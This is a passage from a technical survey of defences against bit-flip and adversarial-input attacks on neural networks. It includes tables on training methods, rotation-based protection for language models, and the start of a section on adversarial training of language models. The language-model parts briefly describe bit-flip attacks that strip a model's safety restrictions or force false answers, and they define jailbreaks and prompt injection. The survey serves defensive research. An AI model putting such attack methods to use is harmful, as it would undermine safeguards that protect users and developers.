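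The damaged network's loss can also be ten to a hundred times the clean loss, and the resulting large gradients would damage the weights being trained. Stutz and colleagues therefore cap each gradient value at ±0.05. As with random flips, they start the attacks only once the network has begun to learn. Even so, the outcome depends heavily on settings such as the attack's step size. Training with too many flips also fails to improve robustness, so for CIFAR-10 they train with 160 flips and test with up to 640.

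### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the worst robust error from 80 attack runs against each network. Each network has about 44 million stored bits. Some runs attacked all the layers, and others attacked only the first or the last. The bottom three networks use the same clipping limit, w_max = 0.05.

| Training method | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
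| Careful quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips (p = 2%) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and adversarial flips (ε = 160) | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Adversarial training clearly outperforms random training only at 320 flips. Random training does slightly better at 160 and 480, and at 640 every network misclassifies more than three-quarters of the images. These are observed error rates, so a better attack could raise any of them.

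Most of the gain from adversarial training at 320 flips comes from the first layer. Attacks on that layer alone gave the clipped network an error of 60.76% and the adversarially trained one 12.33%. Under attacks on the last layer, the error fell only from 35.86% to 26.22%, and these attacks determine the adversarially trained network's final score.

The benefit of adversarial training varies by task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error with 240 flips was 81.16% after random training and 41.66% after adversarial training. Aiming each training attack at a randomly chosen class lowered the error further, to 31.23%. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training reduced the error at 160 flips from 76.74% to 61.06%, but at 240 flips every network's error was above 96%.

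### Why random flips help against chosen ones

Stutz and colleagues were surprised that training on random bit flips protected so well against an attacker, because training on random image noise generally gives little protection against adversarial examples. The number of flips probably explains much of the difference. At p = 2%, each training step flips about 880,000 of the network's bits, including 110,000 top bits, while the attacker in the table can flip at most 640.

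At that rate, the top bit of any given weight flips about once every 50 steps. Even the most sensitive weights are therefore damaged repeatedly, so training favors networks that depend on them less. But random draws will almost never produce the most harmful combination of flips, so training does not specifically favor networks that can withstand it.

A designer who already trains a network to tolerate low-voltage errors therefore also gets considerable protection against a small number of chosen flips without extra training. Adversarial training makes most sense when tests show that a network trained on random flips is still vulnerable to chosen ones, as on MNIST.

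### Binarized weights, and how they failed

Another approach is to binarize the weights, which gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude. Each weight is stored as a single bit that selects either +a or −a, with the same a throughout the layer, so a flip can reverse a weight's sign but cannot increase its magnitude.

A 2020 paper by He and colleagues proposed binarizing networks as a defence. According to Stutz and colleagues, it also concluded that training on adversarial flips was not promising. The binarized ResNet-20 needed 541 flips before it failed on CIFAR-10. That is 19.3 times as many as without the defence, according to a project summary, *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, which implies about 28 flips for the ordinary network. For another classifier, VGG-11, the factor was 480.

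A later version of the bit search pushed the network towards giving one chosen answer to every input, rather than raising the loss in any way it could. It broke the binarized ResNet-20 with 35 flips. This left almost none of the apparent gain, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the targeted search might also break an ordinary network with fewer than 28. The network that Stutz and colleagues trained on random flips needed an average of 2,253 flips to fail under the original search. That figure also overstates the network's robustness, since the stronger attack in the table does most of the same damage with 640.

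### Penalising a steep loss

Several methods change the training loss so that altering a weight has less effect, without injecting any flips. If a change δ moves the weights from w to w + δ, then for small changes

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. At the end of training g is close to zero, so the curvature largely decides how much a small change hurts. A network with low curvature sits in a flat region of the loss, where moving the weights a little makes little difference.

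Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, penalise the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, which measures total curvature. Computing all of H would be too slow for a large network, so they draw a vector v of random +1s and −1s and compute vᵀHv, which equals the trace on average. They apply the penalty only when the measured curvature exceeds its earlier level, because applying it constantly made training unstable.

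One study tested every bit of a small MNIST network with 21,840 weights, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. It counted a weight as fragile if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10%. Standard training left 48.3% of the weights fragile, and Hessian-aware training reduced this to 38.8%. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a well-known method for finding flat regions of the loss, left 48.6% fragile, no improvement over standard training. SAM trains the network to withstand the small shift in its weights that raises the loss most. Flipping an exponent bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor, and flatness over a short distance doesn't guarantee that the network will withstand such a large change.

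The same objection applies to the Hessian penalty. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, it reduced the share of fragile weights only from 43.4% to 36.6%. That helps against random flips, but an attacker who needs only one fragile weight still has millions to choose from. The penalty seems to help more against an attacker who must flip several bits. Pranto and colleagues report that the number of flips needed to destroy a network rose from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50.

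In *FAT-RABBIT*, Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues (2024) train networks so that fewer weights have a large effect on the answer. They combine this with an optimizer, M-SAM, meant to handle the large changes that bit flips cause, and report that the resulting networks resist bit-flip attacks without extra hardware.

### Penalising a wide range

The other factor in the damage formula is Δ, the size of the jump. A few unusually large weights widen a layer's range and so increase Δ for all the other weights.

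In *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*, Chitsaz and colleagues (2023) learn each layer's quantization range during training, favouring narrow ranges as long as accuracy holds up. The method resembles the clipping used by Stutz and colleagues, except that the designer doesn't have to pick a limit by hand. Chitsaz's team reports much better robustness to flips chosen by an attacker and a better trade-off between accuracy and energy use in low-voltage memory.

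LEAN, published in October 2026, penalises both factors. Its range penalty applies to weights larger than 99% of those in their layer, and its second penalty is the average damage score of the most sensitive 1% of weights in the network. Ten extra passes through the training data reduced the number of highly sensitive weights in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 112,000 to 13,000 and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.9%.

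Rahaman and Bhunia tested each penalty with real bit flips. The range penalty alone reduced the average damage of the 100 worst flips from 0.031 to 0.012, and adding the gradient penalty reduced it to 0.009. Used alone at ten times the usual strength, the gradient penalty lowered the gradients, and only about a third as many weights appeared highly sensitive, but the worst real flips did as much damage as before.

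### What survives a common test

Rahaman and Bhunia also tested four earlier defences against the same attack on the same 8-bit ResNet-18. Piecewise clustering, a milder alternative to binarization, pulls each layer's weights towards two values. Forget-and-Rewire spreads the work of the most important connections over others. The table gives accuracy, for which random guessing would score 10%. In the last two columns, an error-correcting code also protects the most sensitive 1% of weights.

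| Defence | 10 flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 300 flips, with code | 500 flips, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 11% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Piecewise clustering | 44% | 11% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| Hessian-aware training | 44% | 11% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| Forget-and-Rewire | 16% | 10% | 10% | 45% | 12% |
| Learned quantization ranges | 80% | 48% | 18% | 94% | 75% |
| LEAN | 81% | 36% | 10% | 95% | 94% |

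Without the code, none of the networks was still useful after 50 flips. The two defences that narrow the range lasted longest, and learned ranges did better than LEAN at 25 flips. Hessian-aware training made almost no difference. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result on ImageNet, because Rahaman and Bhunia gave each defence ten passes of extra training instead of following its original training procedure.

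The error-correcting code protects the most sensitive 1% of weights, which are the attacker's best targets. In an ordinary network, the weights just outside that 1% are nearly as sensitive, so the attacker can target those instead. LEAN leaves fewer such weights. Its network kept at least 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs, but one of the three collapsed by 500 flips. Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate the code itself. They counted every flip in a protected bit as repaired, which assumes that an attacker can never build up more than 12 errors in one 127-bit block before the hardware corrects them.

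An attacker with a narrower aim can still succeed. Rahaman and Bhunia tested a targeted attack that makes a network mistake one class for another, using 30 flips with the code in place. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LEAN reduced the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 3.9%. On the ImageNet version, the rate was 90.7% without LEAN and 92.0% with it. LEAN ranks weights by their combined effect on all classes, so a weight that matters to only one class in a thousand ranks low.

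These networks failed within 50 to 100 flips, whereas those of Stutz and colleagues kept most of their accuracy after 160. The type of normalization may account for much of the gap. Batch normalization, which ResNet-18 normally uses, rescales activations with averages saved during training. Group normalization, which Stutz and colleagues used for their main results, computes new averages for every input. When they attacked clipped networks with 160 flips from the older bit search, the error was 14.84% with group normalization and 89.48% with batch normalization. The search did not change the normalization settings, but flips elsewhere probably shift the activations so far that the saved averages no longer fit, while new averages partly cancel the shift. If a designer is free to choose the type of normalization, that choice may matter more than any of the penalties.

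### Numbers that stay in high precision

All these defences harden the quantized weights, but most quantized networks also contain some floating-point numbers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (November 2026) measured the effect of flipping a single random bit in one group of these numbers. In a ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in a quantized group.

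The attack built on this finding, CoarseHammer, needs neither gradients nor the values of the weights. It finds the high-precision groups by their size and number format and flips any bits in them. In simulations that let the attacker place flips exactly, it reduced all ten test models to random guessing in at least 81.5% of attempts, with a median of no more than 24 flips. Four flips were enough for ResNet-18, or six with an existing defence called Aegis.

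Stutz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by quantizing everything the network learns, including its normalization settings. Their threat model still leaves out the numbers that set each layer's quantization range, which also matter for accidental faults. *Mind the Scaling Factors*, a 2022 study, found that networks trained to resist adversarial inputs failed more often under hardware errors than ordinarily trained networks did, and linked the difference to their quantization scales.

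### Language models

Yan and colleagues found that a single flipped bit can cripple a large language model. Attackers can also target specific behaviors. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) cite an attack that removed a model's safety restrictions with fewer than 25 flips. Their own attack uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model answer a chosen question falsely, and it affects answers to other questions much less than earlier attacks did.

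Nobody appears to have published a large-scale attempt to train a language model for fault tolerance. The closest is a preliminary test by Rahaman and Bhunia, who applied LEAN to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using only a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra training text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

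Without an error-correcting code, ten flips destroyed all three models, with or without LEAN. When a code protected the most sensitive 1% of weights, the results were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, ten flips raised perplexity from 12.6 to 20.8 with LEAN, but only from 12.2 to 12.5 without it. After 50 flips, perplexity was lower with LEAN (42) than without it (122), though a model at 42 is badly damaged. The largest of the three models failed by 50 flips with or without LEAN.

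The most effective published defence for language models, *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), needs no training. Liu and Chen began by tracing failures caused by a single flipped bit. One flip in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. The flip changed a weight that multiplied the largest activation entering its layer. An error of ΔW in a weight that multiplies activation xⱼ changes the layer's output by xⱼΔW, so larger activations make the same error worse. Language models often have a few activation channels with far larger values than the rest. In one small model, OPT-125M, a channel reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip could change the output some 30 times as much there.

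The defence spreads these large activations over many channels. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, so it can go into the middle of a layer's multiplication without changing the result:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The software computes QᵀW once, stores it in place of the original weights, and rotates the activations as the model runs. The rotation is a series of small mixing steps, each of which turns a pair of values (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). A large activation paired with a zero, (a, 0), becomes two of size a/√2. After 12 rounds, one activation is spread over 4,096 channels at 1/64 of its original size. Llama-2-7B's largest activation in the layer above, 9.44, would contribute about 0.15 to each channel. Other activations also contribute, so a channel's total can be larger. To save time, the method mixes the largest activations more thoroughly than the others.

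Liu and Chen ran the bit search on eight models with 125 million to about 14 billion weights, all stored as 8-bit integers, and counted the flips needed to push perplexity above 100. Unprotected models needed 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M needed 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 99, while the other six were still below the threshold when the test ended at 100 flips. Qwen2.5-7B performed about as well on three sets of test questions after the 100 flips as before.

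Rotation also helped with random faults. At a bit error rate of 0.03%, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded a perplexity of 100 in 34 of 1,000 trials without protection, while its highest perplexity with rotation was 8.43. On an Nvidia H200, the method made the models 5–14% slower at reading a prompt and up to 10% slower at producing each token.

Much of this benefit comes from rotation in general. Liu and Chen also tested QuaRot, an existing rotation meant to make models easier to quantize, not to defend them. It matched their method on the five largest of the eight models and did worse on the three smallest.

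In these tests, the attacker could see the stored weights and their gradients but not the details of the rotation. Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows everything and wants to recreate one of the known single-bit failures. This attacker needed between 1,906 and 12,197 flips, but they point out that some other attack might need far fewer. They also allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of the model's main layers, not in its quantization scales or normalization settings. CoarseHammer exploits flips in high-precision numbers. In the four language models tested with it, these flips did far more damage than flips in the quantized weights.

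## Training on adversarial inputs

An attacker who alters the input needs no access to the memory that holds the weights. Training against this attacker works the same way as training against chosen bit flips, but the inner search for the most harmful change is easier. A colour value can change by an amount small enough that its effect can be predicted from the gradient.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

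For a linear classifier, the inner search can be solved exactly. The classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products and a constant b. It predicts class y = +1 or y = −1 according to the sign of the total. Its margin on an example with true class y is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, every input may move by up to ε. Moving xᵢ by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, whatever the other inputs do, so the harm adds up:

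worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, b is −0.5, the inputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and the correct class is +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower the margin by 0.7 by changing the inputs to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The margin is then −0.1, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. With a budget below 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17, no attacker could change the classifier's answer.

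Logistic regression, a standard way to train such a classifier, turns a margin m into a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Adversarial training only requires using the worst margin instead of the ordinary one, which raises the loss in the example from 0.44 to 0.74. Training can then lower the loss by increasing the ordinary margin or by shrinking the absolute values of the weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares adversarial training with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the absolute weights to the loss. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however well the classifier does, whereas the adversarial term is inside the loss function and its effect fades once the margin is large. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on a network's first layer was too strong, leaving the network stuck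 at over 5% error on its training data, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network's loss is not linear in its input, but close to any given image the gradient provides a linear approximation. Applying the linear answer to that approximation gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights. FGSM calculates this gradient only once and moves every colour value up or down by the full ε.

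With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM caused a digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, generating new adversarial examples at every step. This reduced the error under FGSM to 17.9%. On this easy task, adversarial training also slightly lowered the error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

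Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. When every pixel was randomly shifted by +ε or −ε during training, the error under FGSM was still 86.2%. The effects of random shifts mostly cancel, so the noisy inputs are rarely difficult for the network.

### Several steps: projected gradient descent

The linear approximation gets worse as ε grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

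xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, for example, a colour value that starts at 120 may not rise above 128. If it has reached 125, two upward steps of 2 would take it to 129, and the projection lowers it to 128.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the inner part of a min-max problem:

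min over w of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The training loop is short:

1. Take a batch of images and their correct classes.
2. Shift every colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifted images, and move each colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project each value back into the budget and the valid range of 0 to 255.
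5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, update the weights to lower the loss, and discard the altered images.

In step 6, the program treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the inner search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for ordinary networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

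The CIFAR-10 experiments used K = 7, α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The best network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Networks trained on FGSM alone had no resistance to PGD at this budget. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer to every image, even though ordinary training worked on the same networks. A robust classifier must give one answer throughout the box of permitted images around each example, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes.

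### Steps, step size and the TRADES loss

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with K = 7 attack steps requires roughly eight times as much. Extra steps find images that raise the loss further, but the loss levels off after a few steps.

The step size has to suit the number of steps, K. Seven steps of 2 can move a colour value by 14, nearly the full width of the permitted range (16). With steps of 0.5, the same attack could move it by only 3.5 and would often stop well short of the worst image. Very large steps jump from one edge of the range to the other and miss the values in between.

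The loss itself offers a further choice. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. In the earlier hypothetical test of 100 images, these were 10% and 35%. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each, and *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives its usual form:

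L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far one list is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the altered one. The first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 6 the total loss is 1.46, nearly all of it from the change in the probabilities. The method of Mądry and colleagues uses only the altered image, so its loss would be −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

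Increasing β makes the network more robust and less accurate. Zhang and colleagues (who write 1/λ for β) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

In TRADES, raising β from 1 to 3 increases robust accuracy by five points and lowers clean accuracy by about three. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by two. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack.

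In TRADES, the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a tiny random shift. The divergence term doesn't require labels, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it.

### Shifting the weights as well

Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method, adds a small worst-case shift v to the weights during training:

min over w of max over v of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w + v), y) ]

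After attacking the images, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the training gradient there, applies the update and removes the shift. In each layer, the size of the shift v may not exceed a small fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. The method resembles sharpness-aware minimization, except that the images are adversarial too. It favours flat regions of the loss, where robustness learned on the training images is more likely to carry over to new ones.

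Weight perturbation improves robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks that mainly uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is usually harsher than PGD alone. On the classifier WideResNet-34-10, the TRADES entry has 53.08% robust accuracy, while the entry with weight perturbation has 56.17% and slightly higher clean accuracy. The gain is smaller among entries that use extra photographs, where a WideResNet-28-10 with weight perturbation scores 60.04%, half a percentage point above a 2019 entry for the same design.

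### More data and larger networks

Extra data has raised robust accuracy more than any change to the loss. In 2020, one team trained two WideResNet-70-16 networks, one with additional photographs and one without. RobustBench lists their robust accuracy as 65.87% and 57.14%, respectively.

A generative model can supply extra training images in place of photographs. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a Vision Transformer on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design borrowed from language models.

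| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Adding generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy, and a network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. Generated images add variety, which helps because a large network learns little more from 50,000 real photographs after hundreds of passes. With this much data, the choice of β also mattered less. Robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% for every β from 2 to 6, while clean accuracy fell by two points.

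The effect of network size is clearest in three RobustBench entries from 2021 that come from the same team and use the same 100 million generated images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights, and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. Clean accuracy rose less, from 87.35% for the smallest network to 88.74% for the largest.

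### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training is attractive because it takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. However, it can fail suddenly, and the usual measurements can wrongly indicate that it worked.

When this failure occurs, FGSM accuracy jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, while PGD accuracy drops to nearly 0% within a few passes through the data, and often within one. Clean accuracy may not fall at all, so the network will seem to have improved to anyone who records only clean and FGSM accuracy. Running a short PGD attack on a few held-out images at regular intervals reveals the failure.

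In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the fixed length of the step. Plain FGSM moves every colour value by exactly ε, so the network can learn to lower the loss at that distance and leave it high at shorter ones. When they tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255, its accuracy was high against FGSM attacks of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller attack should have been easier to withstand. PGD finds the weak region by taking smaller steps.

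PertAlign, an early warning proposed in the same paper, measures the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the attack. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle is close to 1. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The check adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients.

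A common fix is to start FGSM from a random point in the budget, which makes the perturbations more varied. SORA also adjusts the step size as training proceeds:

α* = α₀ / (1 − v), but never more than 2ε

Here v is roughly the slope of the loss after the step divided by the slope before it, averaged over recent batches. If the loss is still rising as fast as before, v is close to 1 and the formula gives a long step. If the slope has halved, v is 0.5. With α₀ = 0.02, the step is then 0.04, or about 10/255. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*.

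On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest permitted step, so adjusting the step made little difference. The adjustment mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where plain FGSM training scored 0.42% under AutoAttack, two improved single-step methods scored about 1.9%, and SORA scored 35.54%. Those two methods work well on standard datasets but did poorly on PathMNIST, so a designer who applies either one to new data has to check for collapse again.

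### Robust overfitting

Training with many attack steps usually avoids that collapse, but robust accuracy on test images can still decline gradually. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps of PGD peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls significantly as training continues.

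Robust overfitting appears in the training log as a widening gap between robust accuracy on training images and on held-out ones. The adversarial training loss doesn't show the problem because it keeps improving. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that clean validation error stayed flat while adversarial validation error was still changing, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

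Early stopping remains a standard remedy. According to Wu and colleagues, a widely copied 2023 recipe is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 steps of PGD after every pass through the training data, and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Wu's team skipped this step and used the final network. They could apparently do so because they had 50 million generated images, and their longest training runs produced their most robust networks.

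### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench makes it possible to compare networks from different years under similar attacks. These are some of the main advances at a budget of 8/255 (the TRADES entry used a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255):

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
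| 2019 | Unlabelled extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) led the leaderboard as of April 2026, but some lists put another network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of how far robust networks trail ordinary ones in clean accuracy, names MeanSparse as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

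MeanSparse takes the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that removes small variations in its activations. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. A further attack, designed to get around the misleading gradients that such an operation can produce, lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. MeanSparse also modified the 71.07% network from 2023, and the result scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the stronger attack. The apparent gains therefore probably came from hampering AutoAttack rather than from real robustness.

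Wu and colleagues appear to have published the highest result for a plain adversarially trained network. Their largest Vision Transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The model is not on the April 2026 leaderboard and has not been tested with the kind of additional attack that lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy, but it has no added operation that would obviously cause AutoAttack to overestimate its robustness.

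### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training. These formulas, fitted to many training runs, predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They showed that earlier leading methods were far from efficient and could have reached the same robustness with less computing power. The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power is available. Part of the reason is that some permitted changes alter an image so much that people no longer recognize its original class.

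*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used scaling laws to study how much longer computing power could keep improving robustness, and concluded that computing power alone is not enough.

Wu and colleagues' result suggests that the type of network matters too. They had a sixth as many generated images as Bartoldson's team, of slightly lower quality, and still scored 1.26 points higher. A scaling law fitted to one family of networks may therefore be too pessimistic about another. But they too gained little from longer training relative to the extra computation, as five times as many passes through the data raised the large Vision Transformer's score from 72.17% to 74.97%.

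### Training only some of the weights

Adversarial training of a large network also needs a lot of memory, because the program has to store a gradient and other running values for every weight. LoRA, a common way to save memory in ordinary training, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, but it works less well for adversarial training.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in a Vision Transformer received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, spends one pass through the data finding the weights with the largest adversarial gradients and then trains only those. They compared it with LoRA and full training on CIFAR-10, starting each time from a network that had already learned from ImageNet:

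| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

SAFT uses 15% less memory than full training but takes just as long, because it still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. On two other networks, its robust accuracy was two to three percentage points lower than with full training. LoRA fell much further behind on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where it scored 4.89%, compared with 14.34% for SAFT and 14.92% for full training.

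SAFT works because of how it chooses which weights to train. Under 20 steps of PGD, its robust accuracy was 44.41%, but this fell to 25.36% when Wang and colleagues chose the weights by their gradients on clean images, and to 11.92% when they trained a random 5% instead. The selection does become outdated during training, and by the tenth pass only about 56% of the chosen weights would have been chosen again.

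All three robust accuracies in the table are more than 30 points below the record. The runs lasted 40 passes and used no generated images, so SAFT is a way to get moderate robustness with less compute, and it has not been shown to improve the highest-ranked models.

### Why this is not a proof

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds. But PGD does not compute the worst-case loss. It finds one harmful perturbation, and the true maximum may be higher:

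L(f(x + δ_found; w), y) ≤ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y)

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that the training attack finds, but it does not guarantee that the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations also falls. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, the loss found by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is close to zero, while projected gradient descent (PGD) can make the network misclassify almost every image.

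Mądry and colleagues provided the best evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum by attacking each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss. A more thorough search also found more errors, lowering their MNIST network's robust accuracy from 93.2% with 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starting points.

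For the linear classifier with three weights, subtracting 3.5ε from the margin gives the exact worst case, so the calculation is a proof. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bound is low, no perturbation in the budget can cause a high loss, even one that no attack has found.

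## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can change every colour value in an image by a tiny amount, but a language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only add, delete or swap whole tokens. The attacker can use the gradient to estimate which swap might help, but still has to test it on the model.

Distance is also a poor way to limit changes to text, because adding the word "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. Researchers therefore restrict what the attacker may write. One common rule lets the attacker add a suffix of up to m tokens to a fixed request. Another allows any rewording that preserves the request.

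Adversarial training of language models aims to prevent harmful answers, which can take countless forms, rather than wrong labels. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result.

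### The cost of searching for text

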